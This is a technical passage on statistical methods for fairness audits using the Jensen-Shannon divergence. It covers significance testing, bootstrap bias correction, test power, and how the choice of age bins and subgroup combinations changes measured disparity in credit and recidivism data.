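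*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) warns that some statistics must be divided by their estimated standard error before a permutation test is reliable. This problem arises when the hypothesis concerns a single figure, such as an average, because the groups may differ in other ways that shuffling would hide. A JSD test avoids the problem because its hypothesis is that the groups' entire distributions are the same.

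### Bootstrap intervals

A test gives no range of plausible values for the JSD, so auditors often use the bootstrap. They draw people at random from each group's sample, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the original size, and then recalculate the JSD. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. DeDeo and colleagues point out that the bootstrap is impossible for the KL divergence, because a new sample can leave a bin empty and make the result infinite.

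For the JSD, the simple version of the interval is too high. The original sample already contains chance differences between the groups, and resampling adds more. With two identical groups of 500 and ten bins, the JSD averages 0.0065 bits in the samples and about 0.013 bits in the resamples. The interval will also almost never include zero, because the JSD is zero only when the resampled groups match exactly. An auditor should therefore not use the interval to test whether there is any disparity.

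DeDeo and colleagues correct the estimate by subtracting the amount that resampling added:

corrected JSD = 2 × measured JSD − average JSD of the resamples.

If the measured JSD is 0.020 bits and the resamples average 0.0265, the corrected value is 0.0135. The corrected value can be slightly negative when the groups are very similar. DeDeo and colleagues developed the method to compare the language of guilty and not-guilty trials at London's Old Bailey, and tested it on entropy and mutual information. The correction does not remove random error. In their simulations of mutual information between two variables with four values each, the typical error was 0.053 bits with 256 observations, which is more than the JSD in the three-score example.

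Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, measured disparity by the variance of a model's performance across groups. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with the same true performance, so the true variance was zero. In 1,000 simulations, the uncorrected 95% bootstrap intervals never included zero. Subtracting the sampling noise once did not help, because the bootstrap had added noise of its own. When they subtracted both, the intervals included zero more than 99% of the time.

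### Many subgroups at once

The more pairs of subgroups an auditor compares, the more likely at least one pair will appear to differ by chance. If the ten comparisons between five subgroups were independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The highest pairwise JSD is especially misleading because it tends to involve the smallest subgroup, whose estimates are the noisiest.

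Setting a minimum group size, as BRIO does, reduces the noise, but Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups could further marginalise already marginalised people. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) keep the small groups and adjust the bootstrap instead. Estimates for small groups vary so much that the ordinary bootstrap cannot predict the largest error across all groups. Cherian and Candès make the calculation stable by giving small groups less weight. The resulting bounds hold for every group at once, although they are wide for the small ones.

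They also developed a method for flagging disparities and applied it to 58 subgroups in the COMPAS data, defined by combinations of race, gender and age. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, while limiting the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. These methods apply to averages such as error rates, so an auditor could use them for selection rates but not directly for the JSD.

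### Significant and large are different things

A p-value depends on both the sample size and the size of the disparity. The table illustrates this for two groups of equal size and ten bins. The last column converts the JSD into a gap in selection rates, using the upper limit on total variation distance from the previous section.

| People in each group | Average JSD if the groups are identical (bits) | JSD needed for significance at 5% (bits) | Largest gap in selection rates at that JSD |
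|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.122 | 41 points |
| 500 | 0.0065 | 0.0122 | 13 points |
| 5,000 | 0.00065 | 0.00122 | 4.1 points |
| 50,000 | 0.000065 | 0.000122 | 1.3 points |

With 50,000 people in each group, a JSD of 0.00013 bits is statistically significant, even though no threshold at the edge of a bin would produce a gap between the groups of even 1.5 percentage points in the sample. With 50 people in each group, a gap of 30 points could go undetected. A disparity with a small p-value is probably not zero, but a large p-value may only mean that the sample is small.

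Credit scoring has the same difficulty. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* observes that fixed cut-offs are hard to justify statistically and that p-values are doubtful with the large samples banks use. It proposes measures of effect size instead, including the overlap between two distributions. For binned scores, the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, or 80% in the three-score example. Lee and colleagues also treat significance tests and distances between distributions as separate kinds of fairness metric. An audit report should give the corrected JSD and an interval alongside any p-value.

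### How much data an audit needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real disparity. Karasan and Hekimoğlu estimated it by simulation for the JSD, the KL divergence and the PSI, using two normal distributions whose means were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. This shift corresponds to a JSD of about 0.011 bits and a gap in selection rates of up to 10 percentage points.

With 200 people in each sample, the JSD test detected the shift 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the other two measures. Its power rose to 55% with 400 people per sample and 97% with 1,000, where the three measures were almost equal. Adding people to only one sample helped much less. With 200 in one and 1,000 in the other, power remained below 50%, which is discouraging for audits of small minorities.

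When the distributions were identical, the JSD test gave a false alarm in 3.4% to 4.7% of simulations, against a target of 5%. With 1,000 people in each sample, the PSI's rate of 4.1% was closer to the target than the JSD's 3.8%, although the paper's abstract describes the JSD's rates as the "closest to 5%" of the three measures. The JSD test was conservative, which helps to explain its lower power in small samples.

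Karasan and Hekimoğlu then compared default probabilities from three financial models, using ten equal-count bins and 1,000 simulated borrowers. The JSDs ranged from 0.031 to 0.194 nats, all above their cut-off of 0.0123. Their formula gives a cut-off of 0.0042 for two samples of 1,000, but the results are significant with either cut-off. They did not use any real lending data.

Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, ask a different question about sample size. An observer knows both distributions and receives N scores that all come from one of them. How large must N be for the observer to identify the source with an error rate of at most ε? If the JSD is d bits, it is enough to have

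N ≥ ln(1/ε) / (d ln 2),

provided the observer uses the best method, which adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for every score. The error rate of this method falls exponentially with N, and the proof shows that it falls at a rate of at least d ln 2 per score. For the three-score example and an error rate of 5%, about 100 scores are sufficient.

The observer might instead guess the source from each score separately and take a majority vote. This ignores how strongly each score points to one group, and the sufficient number of scores becomes 2 ln(1/ε)/d², or about 3,300 in the example. Halving the JSD doubles the earlier number and quadruples this one. Neither is the sample size for an audit, because an auditor does not know the true distributions and has to estimate them. Still, even a divergence as small as 0.043 bits per score is enough to identify a group with near certainty from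 a large enough batch of its scores.

### Power and binning in KAISEN

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a fairness audit on 12,000 synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases. KAISEN measures gaps in error rates and calibration and does not use the JSD. Its main measure is the equalized-odds difference, the largest gap between two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

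The study also compared two ways of binning scores to measure calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual risk across ten score bins. The average error was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-count bins. The two methods ranked the groups almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, but the error for a single group differed by as much as 0.069. An auditor could run the same check on the JSD, though its rankings might be less stable.

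Low power was a more serious problem. In a simulation with a true error-rate gap of five percentage points, the test had 9% power with 500 patients in each group, 45% with 4,000 and 88% with 12,000. These figures are rough, since the same table lists a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points for groups of 8,000 but gives only 73% power to detect a gap of five. Error-rate audits need particularly large samples because the true positive rate is calculated only from patients who had the disease, whereas the JSD uses every patient's score.

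The median subgroup in the audit had only 308 patients. Age groups differed by 11 points on average, yet the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the disease, too few to reliably detect a gap below 33 points. Roy and colleagues therefore warn against reading the lack of significance as evidence that the model treats age groups equally, and recommend reporting the minimum detectable gap next to each measured gap.

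## How the choice of age bins changes the result

To calculate a JSD, an auditor needs a score distribution for each subgroup, which requires enough people in each one. Sex and ethnicity usually come in categories, but age is a number. The German Credit data include ages from 19 to 75, so treating every year as a subgroup would produce 57 subgroups averaging about 18 people. Grouping by exact date of birth would produce even smaller subgroups, because hardly anyone would share one. A group of one person has only one score, so the JSD between two such groups is always 0 if their scores fall in the same bin and 1 if they don't.

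Lee and colleagues sort ages into bins before calculating the JSD because a continuous attribute has infinitely many values, which would give infinitely many score distributions to compare. They still train their model with exact ages.

It is less obvious where the bin edges should go. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, use the US ban on age discrimination in lending as an example. They ask whether each year of age should be a protected group or a few broad classes are enough, and how a developer should choose the thresholds between classes. They consider most such questions social rather than technical.

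### Age bins in published work

Published studies choose different age bins, even when they use the same data. Coraglia and colleagues cut the German Credit data at 27, 37 and 47 without giving a reason. Buda and colleagues cut them at 25, 40 and 60, although the two papers appeared in the same year, share three authors and use the same tool. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses cuts at 30, 40 and 50. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) divides the age range into three equal parts, which puts the cuts at 37.7 and 56.3.

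The COMPAS file that ProPublica published includes age categories with cuts at 25 and 45. *COMPAS Recidivism*, a tutorial for the bias-measurement toolkit FairLens, uses these categories. Lee and colleagues instead divide the people in the file into thirds by age.

| Data | Age groups | Source |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0–27, 27–37, 37–47, over 47 | Coraglia and colleagues |
| German Credit | 0–24, 25–39, 40–59, 60 and over | Buda and colleagues |
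| German Credit | Under 30, 30–40, 40–50, over 50 | *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* |
| German Credit | 18.9–37.7, 37.7–56.3, 56.3–75.1 | *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* |
| COMPAS | 0–27, 28–37, 38 and over | Lee and colleagues |
| COMPAS | Under 25, 25–45, over 45 | FairLens |

Different age cutoffs also produce groups of very different sizes. The age categories in the COMPAS file contain 1,347, 3,532 and 1,293 people, so the middle group is larger than the other two combined. In Buda and colleagues' version of German Credit, 54% of borrowers are between 25 and 39, and only 5% are 60 or over.

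The ages in the COMPAS data need checking. In all twelve records printed in the FairLens tutorial, the listed age is two to four years higher than the person's age at screening. One man, born in April 1947, was 66 when COMPAS scored him in August 2013, but he is listed as 69. Anyone listed as 25 or 26 was therefore probably under 25 at screening. An auditor can avoid this error by calculating ages from the dates of birth and screening, which are both in the file.

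### A worked example

Suppose a model labels people as high or low risk, and an auditor has four equally large age groups, A to D, from youngest to oldest. The model labels 50% of A, 20% of B, 20% of C and 50% of D as high risk. The table gives the JSD in bits for several ways of combining neighbouring groups.

| Age groups | High-risk shares | Multi-group JSD | Maximum pairwise | Average pairwise | Minimum pairwise |
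|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B, C+D | 0.35, 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B+C+D | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| A+B, C, D | 0.35, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0 |

A single cut in the middle puts one 50% group and one 20% group in each half, so the halves are identical and the JSD is zero. Comparing the youngest group with everybody else gives 0.030 bits. With all four groups, the maximum pairwise JSD is 0.073 bits, between a 50% group and a 20% group. Four of the six pairs have this value and the other two have zero, so the average is 0.049 bits.

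In real data too, the youngest and oldest groups can both differ from the middle-aged in the same direction. In *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*, a random forest trained on German Credit gave a good rating to 68% of the youngest group, 75% of the middle group and 72% of the oldest. These differences are much smaller than those in the example, but a single cut in the middle of the age range would partly cancel them out in the same way.

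### What happens when an auditor splits a bin

The multi-group JSD can never fall when an auditor splits an age bin. Suppose bin c has score distribution P_c and contains a share π of all people. The auditor splits it into two parts with shares π₁ and π₂ and distributions P₁ and P₂. The pooled distribution P̄ doesn't change, because the people in the audit are the same. For the first part, the logarithm in the KL divergence separates into two terms:

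log₂(P₁/P̄) = log₂(P₁/P_c) + log₂(P_c/P̄).

The same holds for the second part. Since P_c is the weighted average of P₁ and P₂, the terms with P_c/P̄ add up to π KL(P_c‖P̄), which is what the bin contributed before the split. The remaining terms add

π₁ KL(P₁‖P_c) + π₂ KL(P₂‖P_c).

Splitting a bin that holds a share π of the people increases the multi-group JSD by π times the JSD between the bin's two parts. The increase cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two parts have the same score distribution. In the example, the halves A+B and C+D each hold 50% of the people, and the JSD between the two groups in each half is 0.073 bits. Splitting both halves therefore raises the total from zero to 2 × 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.073 bits.

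The maximum pairwise JSD cannot fall either, because the JSD is convex. If w is the share of bin c's members who belong to part 1, then for any other group with distribution Q,

JSD(P_c, Q) ≤ w JSD(P₁, Q) + (1 − w) JSD(P₂, Q).

An auditor could label each person in bin c 1 or 2, according to which part of the bin they belong to, and label people in the other group at random in the same proportions. If the auditor then sorts people by both score and label, the JSD between the groups equals the right-hand side of the inequality. Ignoring the labels merges the cells that share a score, which leaves P_c and Q. Merging cells can never raise a JSD, so the JSD between P_c and Q is at most the right-hand side.

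At least one of the two parts must therefore be as far from Q as the whole bin was, or further. If bin c belonged to the pair with the highest JSD, one of its parts forms a pair with a JSD at least as high. Otherwise, the split leaves the highest pair unchanged.

The average pairwise divergence can rise or fall when age bins are split. In the example, it rises from 0.030 bits with A against the rest to 0.049 bits with four groups. But suppose the high-risk shares from youngest to oldest were 50%, 50%, 20% and 20%. With a single cut in the middle, the average would be 0.073 bits. Splitting each half into its two identical groups would lower it by a third, to 0.049 bits, because two of the six pairs would compare identical groups. Splitting each half into more and more identical groups would bring the average down towards half of its original value.

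In their audit, Buda and colleagues average the divergence over six pairs of age groups, while sex has only one pair. A disparity between young and old could therefore look smaller than an equally large one between men and women.

The minimum divergence between any two age groups usually falls when a bin is split, because the split adds a pair of neighbouring groups, and people of similar ages tend to have similar scores. It can also rise, as in the example, where it goes from 0 to 0.017 when the auditor keeps A+B together and splits C+D. The minimum is a poor summary of disparity because two similar groups bring it close to zero, however different the others are.

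These results apply only when the auditor keeps the existing edges and adds new ones. Replacing the edges 27/37/47 with 25/40/60 moves them, so either set could give the higher JSD. Using all six edges would create seven groups, whose multi-group and maximum pairwise JSDs would be at least as high as with either set alone.

### An example with credit card customers

MathWorks' *Explore Fairness Metrics for Credit Scoring Model*, a software tutorial, uses data on 1,200 credit card customers in four age groups. It builds a scorecard and predicts default for any customer whose estimated probability of default is above 35%. This group includes 50 of the 64 customers under 30 (78%), 293 of the 506 aged 30 to 44 (58%), 123 of the 541 aged 45 to 59 (23%) and 6 of the 89 aged 60 or over (7%). The tutorial does not calculate a JSD, but these counts are enough to do so.

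| Cuts | Multi-group JSD | Maximum pairwise | Average pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 only | 0.025 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 45 only | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 60 only | 0.032 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 30, 45 and 60 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.178 |

With a single age cut, the pairwise JSD is about the same whether the cut is at 30, 45 or 60, but the multi-group JSD varies almost fivefold because it gives little weight to the small groups that a cut at 30 or 60 separates from the rest. Using all three cuts instead of only the one at 45 more than triples the maximum pairwise JSD, which now compares the under-30s with the over-60s. The multi-group JSD hardly changes, because those two groups make up only 13% of customers.

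The tutorial's age groups also differ from the age bins in its scorecard, which has cuts at 33, 37, 40, 46, 48 and 58. The scorecard gives a 29-year-old and a 32-year-old the same points for age, but the audit puts them in different groups. The group from 30 to 44 combines people from four of the scorecard's bins. An auditor who knows the model's cuts could also compare groups based on them, though this would not capture differences that arise through other inputs, such as income.

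### Why a JSD of zero does not prove independence

If scores are independent of age, every age has the same score distribution, so any way of grouping ages gives a JSD of zero. Lee and colleagues use this fact to justify binning. The converse is false. As the cut between B and C shows, broad bins can have the same score distribution, and therefore a JSD of zero, even when scores vary with age within a bin.

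By the splitting formula, broad bins miss the average JSD within the bins, weighted by each bin's share of people. This amount can be large. If the model labelled everyone in A and D high risk and nobody in B or C, the cut in the middle would still give a JSD of zero, while the four-group JSD would be one bit. Regoli and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which people under 30 may fare as well as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

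Checking every possible single age cut would detect any dependence between age and score. If, for every age a, people younger than a have the same score distribution as everyone else, then for any score s, the share of people who are younger than a and score below s is the product of the two separate shares. Age and score are then independent by definition. With ages from 19 to 75, the check takes 56 comparisons.

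*Fair Forests* (2017) measures fairness in a similar way. It found that a decision tree trained to be fair with respect to numeric age was fairer across all possible age splits than a tree trained for one young/old split was at that split. Single cuts can still understate a disparity. In the four-group example, no single cut gives more than 0.030 bits, while comparing A with B gives 0.073.

### Separating the effect of splitting from noise

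The results on splitting also hold for samples, so splitting an age bin raises the multi-group JSD even if the two halves differ only by chance. For example, with 1,000 people and ten score bins, age groups with identical true score distributions would have an average multi-group JSD of about 0.006 bits with two groups and 0.019 bits with four.

The FairLens tutorial shows how noisy the results for small groups can be, although its small group is defined by ethnicity and it uses a different distance measure. In a test set of 1,235 people, the largest distance from the overall distribution was 0.513, for a group of three Native Americans. The distance for the 253 people over 45 was almost as large, at 0.495. Only the distance for the over-45s was statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹², compared with p = 0.30 for the Native Americans).

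An auditor can separate noise from real differences by shuffling the ages, as in a permutation test, and recalculating the JSD with both the coarse and the fine bins. The average increase from coarse to fine bins over many shuffles is what noise alone would produce. If the increase in the unshuffled data is much larger, the fine bins have revealed a real difference.

Noise explains little of the divergence in the credit card example. With only two possible decisions, chance alone would produce an average JSD of about 0.005 bits even for the two smallest age groups, compared with the measured 0.426. With ten score bins instead of two outcomes, the average due to chance would be nine times as high.

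### Where the cut at 25 comes from

Many studies of German Credit split applicants into two groups at age 25. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) traces this choice to a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders, who found that splitting at that age gave the largest gap in credit outcomes between younger and older applicants. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 42.1% of the 190 people aged 25 or under were bad credit risks, compared with 27.2% of the 810 older people.

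Kamiran and Calders' cut at age 25 therefore makes the disparity in these data look larger than any other cut does. The largest of many gaps tends to be partly due to chance, so a significance test that treats 25 as chosen in advance will give too low a p-value. A permutation test can correct for this if the auditor repeats the search for the largest gap after every shuffle. The original search used outcomes rather than model scores, but a model trained on the same outcomes is likely to reproduce much of the pattern.

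Later studies have applied the split at 25 to other data. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* uses it for all seven of its credit datasets. In *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022), an analysis of a consumer loan dataset suggested a split at 23, but the study kept 25 so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones. Following the convention is reasonable, since nobody chose 25 to make those particular lenders look good or bad, but it may miss the ages at which their models treat people differently.

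Researchers also disagree about where 25-year-olds belong. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) puts them in the older group, while *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* puts them in the younger one. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* describes its groups as below 25 and older than 25, which strictly leaves them out. The *german dataset* in an older version of AIF360, a popular fairness toolkit, counts them as older and the current version counts them as younger, though both versions cite Kamiran and Calders.

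About 40 of the 1,000 borrowers are exactly 25, judging by the group sizes in the survey and in Buda and colleagues' paper. Including them in the younger group increases it from about 150 people to 190, so two studies that both report a cut at 25 may get different results from the same model.

### Choosing cuts to find or hide a disparity

An auditor who wants a particular result can choose from many cuts. For ages 19 to 75, there are 56 positions for a single cut and 27,720 ways to place three. In the four-group example, a company could cut in the middle and report a JSD of zero, while a critic could use all four groups and report 0.073 bits.

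A group can also combine separate age ranges. To make its datasets comparable, *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) combines people under 25 and over 60 into one protected group and compares them with everyone in between. In the four-group example, the same approach would give the full disparity of 0.073 bits, but it would hide almost all the disparity among the credit card customers. The scorecard flags 78% of customers under 30 and 7% of those aged 60 or over, but 37% of the two groups combined, which is close to the 40% of customers in between. The JSD is then 0.0007 bits, compared with 0.426 between the youngest and oldest groups.

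Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call this kind of practice "fairness hacking" and compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes only one with a significant result. Intra-metric fairness hacking means keeping the same fairness metric but adding or removing protected attributes until the result is the desired one, while inter-metric hacking means trying different metrics. Changing the age bins fits the description of intra-metric hacking, since each new way of dividing young from old works like another attribute.

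To demonstrate the problem, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes/no attributes. None of the attributes is related to the model's decisions, but about 50 of them should show a significant disparity at the 5% level by chance. Age cuts offer fewer independent chances of a false positive, because cuts at 25 and 26 put nearly everybody in the same groups.

The usual remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. An auditor who tries seven sets of age bins would need a p-value below 0.7% instead of 5%. This protects a developer against false accusations, but it doesn't help if the developer chooses the bins. As Meding and Hagendorff point out, a company may want a non-significant result, and a stricter threshold makes that easier to get.

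Another remedy from their discussion of p-hacking is to register the analysis with a neutral party before seeing the results. For an age audit, the registered plan should specify

- the cuts, including the group to which each boundary age belongs;
- the score bins;
- whether the result will be the multi-group JSD or the maximum, minimum or average of the pairs.

Registration is not enough if the person who writes the plan already knows the pattern, perhaps from an earlier version of the model. A developer who knows that the youngest and oldest customers get similar scores could register a cut in the middle. The auditor should therefore report results for several sets of bins, preferably by starting with broad groups and splitting them. The splitting formula then shows how much disparity each additional cut reveals. Moving each cut by a year or two also helps, because a result that depends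 on which bin the 25-year-olds are in is not very reliable.

### Combining age with sex or ethnicity

Combining age with another attribute is also a form of splitting, so the same results apply. If an auditor divides each age group into men and women,

JSD for age and sex = JSD for age + average JSD between men and women of the same age group,

where all the terms are multi-group JSDs and the average weights each age group by its size. The combined figure can therefore never be lower than the figure for age alone, or for sex alone.

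The JSD between groups that combine age and sex can be much higher than the JSD for either attribute alone. If the four shares from the worked example were those of young men (50%), young women (20%), older men (20%) and older women (50%), the average would be 35% for the young, the old, men and women. Separate audits of age and sex would then both give a JSD of zero, while the combined groups would have a multi-group JSD of 0.073 bits. Lee and colleagues discuss this problem, usually called fairness gerrymandering, and note that parity across all the combined groups guarantees parity for each attribute, but not the other way round.

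Combining attributes quickly makes the groups too small. Regoli and colleagues observe that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number of people in each falls. Lee and colleagues' COMPAS audit combines three age groups, two sexes and four ethnic categories, which makes 24 subgroups and 276 pairs. Their training set has about 5,000 people, which would be roughly 200 per subgroup if the sizes were equal. But only 71 people in it are over 65, and five of these are men in the "Other" ethnic category.

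Lee and colleagues merged Asian and Native American defendants into the "Other" category because these defendants make up less than 1% of the data. Keeping them separate would be hard, since the 6,172 people in the FairLens version of the file include only 11 Native Americans. About a fifth of the people in the file are women and about a fifth are over 45. If these proportions held for Native Americans, the expected number of Native American women over 45 would be 0.4.

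German Credit's faulty coding makes it impossible to separate men from women reliably. Even with correct coding, its 1,000 people would be too few to divide into many groups. The sex, age and foreign-worker categories in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* form 16 combinations, averaging about 63 people each. When Coraglia and colleagues subdivided nationality groups by financial characteristics such as savings and credit history, BRIO displayed a warning that some of the resulting groups were empty.

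## Choosing age groups by rule, or not grouping at all

Because the result of an audit depends on the age cuts, the auditor needs a defensible way to choose them. The cuts can come from a law or a clinical guideline, from the number of people at each age, or from an algorithm that searches the data. Alternatively, the auditor can use a measure that works with exact ages.

### Legal limits and equal-count groups

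One advantage of legal age limits is that nobody involved in the audit chose them. American employment law protects workers aged 40 or over from age discrimination. US credit rules count applicants aged 62 or over as elderly and bar scoring systems from treating their age as a negative factor. Medicine has similar limits; the stroke risk score CHA₂DS₂-VASc, for example, adds a point at 65 and another at 75.

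An auditor who uses such a limit assumes that people on the same side of it are alike, which is often false. In the credit card data from the previous section, the scorecard flags 78% of customers under 30 and 23% of those aged 45 to 59, but a limit at 60 puts them in the same group.

Equal-count groups, such as the thirds that Lee and colleagues use for COMPAS, make the estimates for all groups about equally precise. However, the cut points depend on the population, so two lenders with different customers would get different age groups. Small groups at the extremes are also merged into larger ones. If an auditor divided the 1,200 credit card customers into quarters, the 89 people aged 60 or over would share a group with about 211 younger ones. Assuming the flagged share is constant within each original age group, the scorecard would flag about 18% of the oldest quarter and 62% of the youngest.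 The maximum pairwise JSD would be about 0.15 bits, compared with 0.426 for the original groups.

### Searching for the groups that differ most

Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, let an algorithm choose the cuts. For a given number of groups, it looks for the partition that maximises

Σ πₖ (rₖ − r)²,

where πₖ is group k's share of all people, rₖ is the share of the group with a positive outcome or prediction, and r is the overall share. This is the variance of the groups' rates, weighted by group size.

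With two groups, the objective simplifies to π(1 − π)·DI², where π is the first group's share of the population and DI is the difference between the two groups' rates. DI stands for disparate impact, which more often means a ratio. The first group's rate differs from the overall rate by (1 − π)·DI and the second group's by π·DI, so the weighted sum of squares is π(1 − π)²·DI² + (1 − π)π²·DI², which equals π(1 − π)·DI².

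The factor π(1 − π) is largest when the groups are equal in size, so the search does not simply pick the largest gap. The credit card data illustrate this:

| Cut | Share of customers below the cut | Gap in flagged shares | π(1 − π)·DI² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 41 points | 0.0085 |
| 45 | 48% | 40 points | 0.0393 |
| 60 | 93% | 35 points | 0.0085 |

The search would choose 45, although the gap at 30 is slightly larger. The multi-group JSD is also highest at 45, because for yes/no decisions its value in nats is approximately the objective divided by 2r(1 − r) when the groups' rates are close together. Converted to bits, the approximation at 45 is 0.119, and the exact value is 0.122.

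To find the best partition, the algorithm divides the attribute's range into small intervals, calculates the rate for every run of neighbouring intervals, and tries every combination of cuts. Shilova and colleagues also offer a faster method, which clusters the intervals by their rates. This method can put separate ranges into one group if the rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with the attribute, and with age it often doesn't. In the four-group example from the previous section, where the model labels 50%, 20%, 20% and 50% as high risk, clustering would combine the youngest people with the oldest. The full search with three groups would merge only the two middle groups, which preserves the whole multi-group JSD of 0.073 bits.

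The user has to set the number of groups. The objective cannot settle it, because splitting a group never lowers the variance between groups.

### Results for skin tone

Shilova and colleagues first tested their method on 50,000 simulated observations whose positive rate rose in five steps from 10% to 90%. The five groups it found agreed with the true grouping on 99% of pairs of observations. They did not test the method on age.

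Shilova and colleagues then studied skin tone in 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. An image model predicted whether annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". The researchers acknowledge that the label is biased and chose it only as an illustration. On average, the model was less likely to predict "attractive" for women with darker skin.

| Groups | Score with standard cuts | Score with searched cuts |
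|---|---|---|
| Two, by lightness | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| Four, by lightness and hue | 0.054 | 0.084 |
| Six, by an angle that combines lightness and hue | 0.078 | 0.092 |

The search made the most difference when there were few groups. With two groups, the standard cut made both look close to average. With four, the search found a second disadvantaged group in a part of the colour range where the standard cuts showed hardly any disparity. That group's rate was almost 20 points below average.

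The paper calls the scores in the table variances, but they are probably standard deviations. A variance of 0.045 between two groups would require a gap of at least 42 percentage points, which does not fit the paper's description of both groups as close to average. If the scores are standard deviations, the gap was at least 9 points with the standard cut and at least 16 with the searched cut.

### Why the estimate needs fresh data

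The largest of many gaps is partly due to chance, as with the cut at 25 in German Credit. An auditor who searches for the cuts and measures the disparity on the same people will therefore overestimate it on average.

The solution is to choose the cuts using one half of the data and calculate the JSD on the other half. If the best cut in the first half shows a gap of 15 points there but 9 in the second half, the auditor should report 9. The usual corrections for sampling noise still apply, and each half has less statistical power than the full sample.

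In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) use a similar procedure to measure how average predictions vary with a continuous attribute. They estimate the relationship on one half of the test data and evaluate it on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. An auditor could do the same with age cuts, but the two halves may produce different cuts, so the average would not describe a single set of age groups.

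Shilova and colleagues checked their cuts on 26,906 images from another dataset, FFHQ, using the same model. The six groups from CelebA scored 0.090 there, almost as high as the 0.093 for cuts chosen on FFHQ itself, so the cuts reflected a real pattern in the model's predictions. This result is less reassuring for an audit of 1,000 borrowers, because chance has far more influence on which cut scores highest in a sample that small.

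### Unbiased binning has a different aim

Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, also choose cuts by algorithm, but to prevent disparity rather than find it. Organisations often sort attributes such as income into bins before they share a dataset. If most people in the lowest income bin belong to one ethnic group, a model trained on the data can use the bin as a partial indicator of ethnicity. An unbiased binning gives every bin the same demographic mix as the whole dataset, so if women make up 40% of the dataset, they also make up 40% of each bin.

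The algorithm sorts people by the attribute and keeps a running count of each demographic group. It can cut only where the mix so far matches the overall mix. In the paper's toy example, 16 people are half red and half blue, and the group so far is half blue after persons 6, 8, 12 and 14. The people between any two of these points form a balanced bin. For example, since the first six people and the first eight are both half blue, one of persons 7 and 8 must be blue and the other red.

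The algorithm chooses from these candidates the cuts that make the bins as equal in size as possible. It works from left to right and stores the best solution for each candidate and number of bins, so it doesn't need to try every combination. For four bins, one of the best solutions has sizes of 6, 2, 4 and 4. Four equal bins would have put three red people and one blue person in the first bin.

Exact balance is often impossible. When Asudeh and colleagues binned the loan amounts in German Credit and tried to balance men and women, about a third of their samples could not be balanced exactly. This rose to nearly 60% with more bins. With a tolerance of three percentage points, every sample had a solution, and the bins were almost equal in size. With ordinary equal-count bins, the share of women or men in a bin differed from the overall share by up to about 8 points, or more than 10 points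 with five bins.

They also binned age, loan amount and loan duration, and trained a logistic regression to predict bad loans. Halving the imbalance in the bins reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of good ratings from 5.5 points to 0.5. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, but rating every loan good would also give 70% accuracy on the full dataset. The published ratios and differences imply that the share of men with a good rating rose from about 88% to 94%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model flagged fewer people. The results also call for caution because German Credit codes sex unreliably.

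An auditor could use unbiased binning to create age groups with the same proportion of women, so that differences between the age groups do not reflect differences in their sex ratios. Using it to create score bins would defeat the audit, because every bin would have the same demographic mix and the JSD between the demographic groups would be zero whatever scores the model gave. One of the paper's experiments bins the raw COMPAS score this way, balancing the bins by race. That may be useful for preparing data, but a JSD calculated from those bins would not show racial disparity in the scores.

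### Distance covariance

Other measures avoid age groups altogether. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced distance covariance. It compares differences in age with differences in score. Ordinary correlation can be zero when scores fall and then rise again with age, but distance covariance is not.

Draw three people at random, with ages a, a′ and a″ and scores s, s′ and s″. Writing E for the average over all possible draws, the squared distance covariance is

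dCov² = E[|a − a′| |s − s′|] + E|a − a′| E|s − s′| − 2 E[|a − a′| |s − s″|].

Suppose a third of customers are 20 years old and have a score of 0.5, a third are 40 with a score of 0.2, and a third are 60 with a score of 0.5. The correlation between age and score is zero. There are nine equally likely ways to draw two people, and the three terms are as follows:

- In four of the nine draws, the ages differ by 20 years and the scores by 0.3, so the product is 6. In the others it is zero. The average is 24/9 = 2.667.
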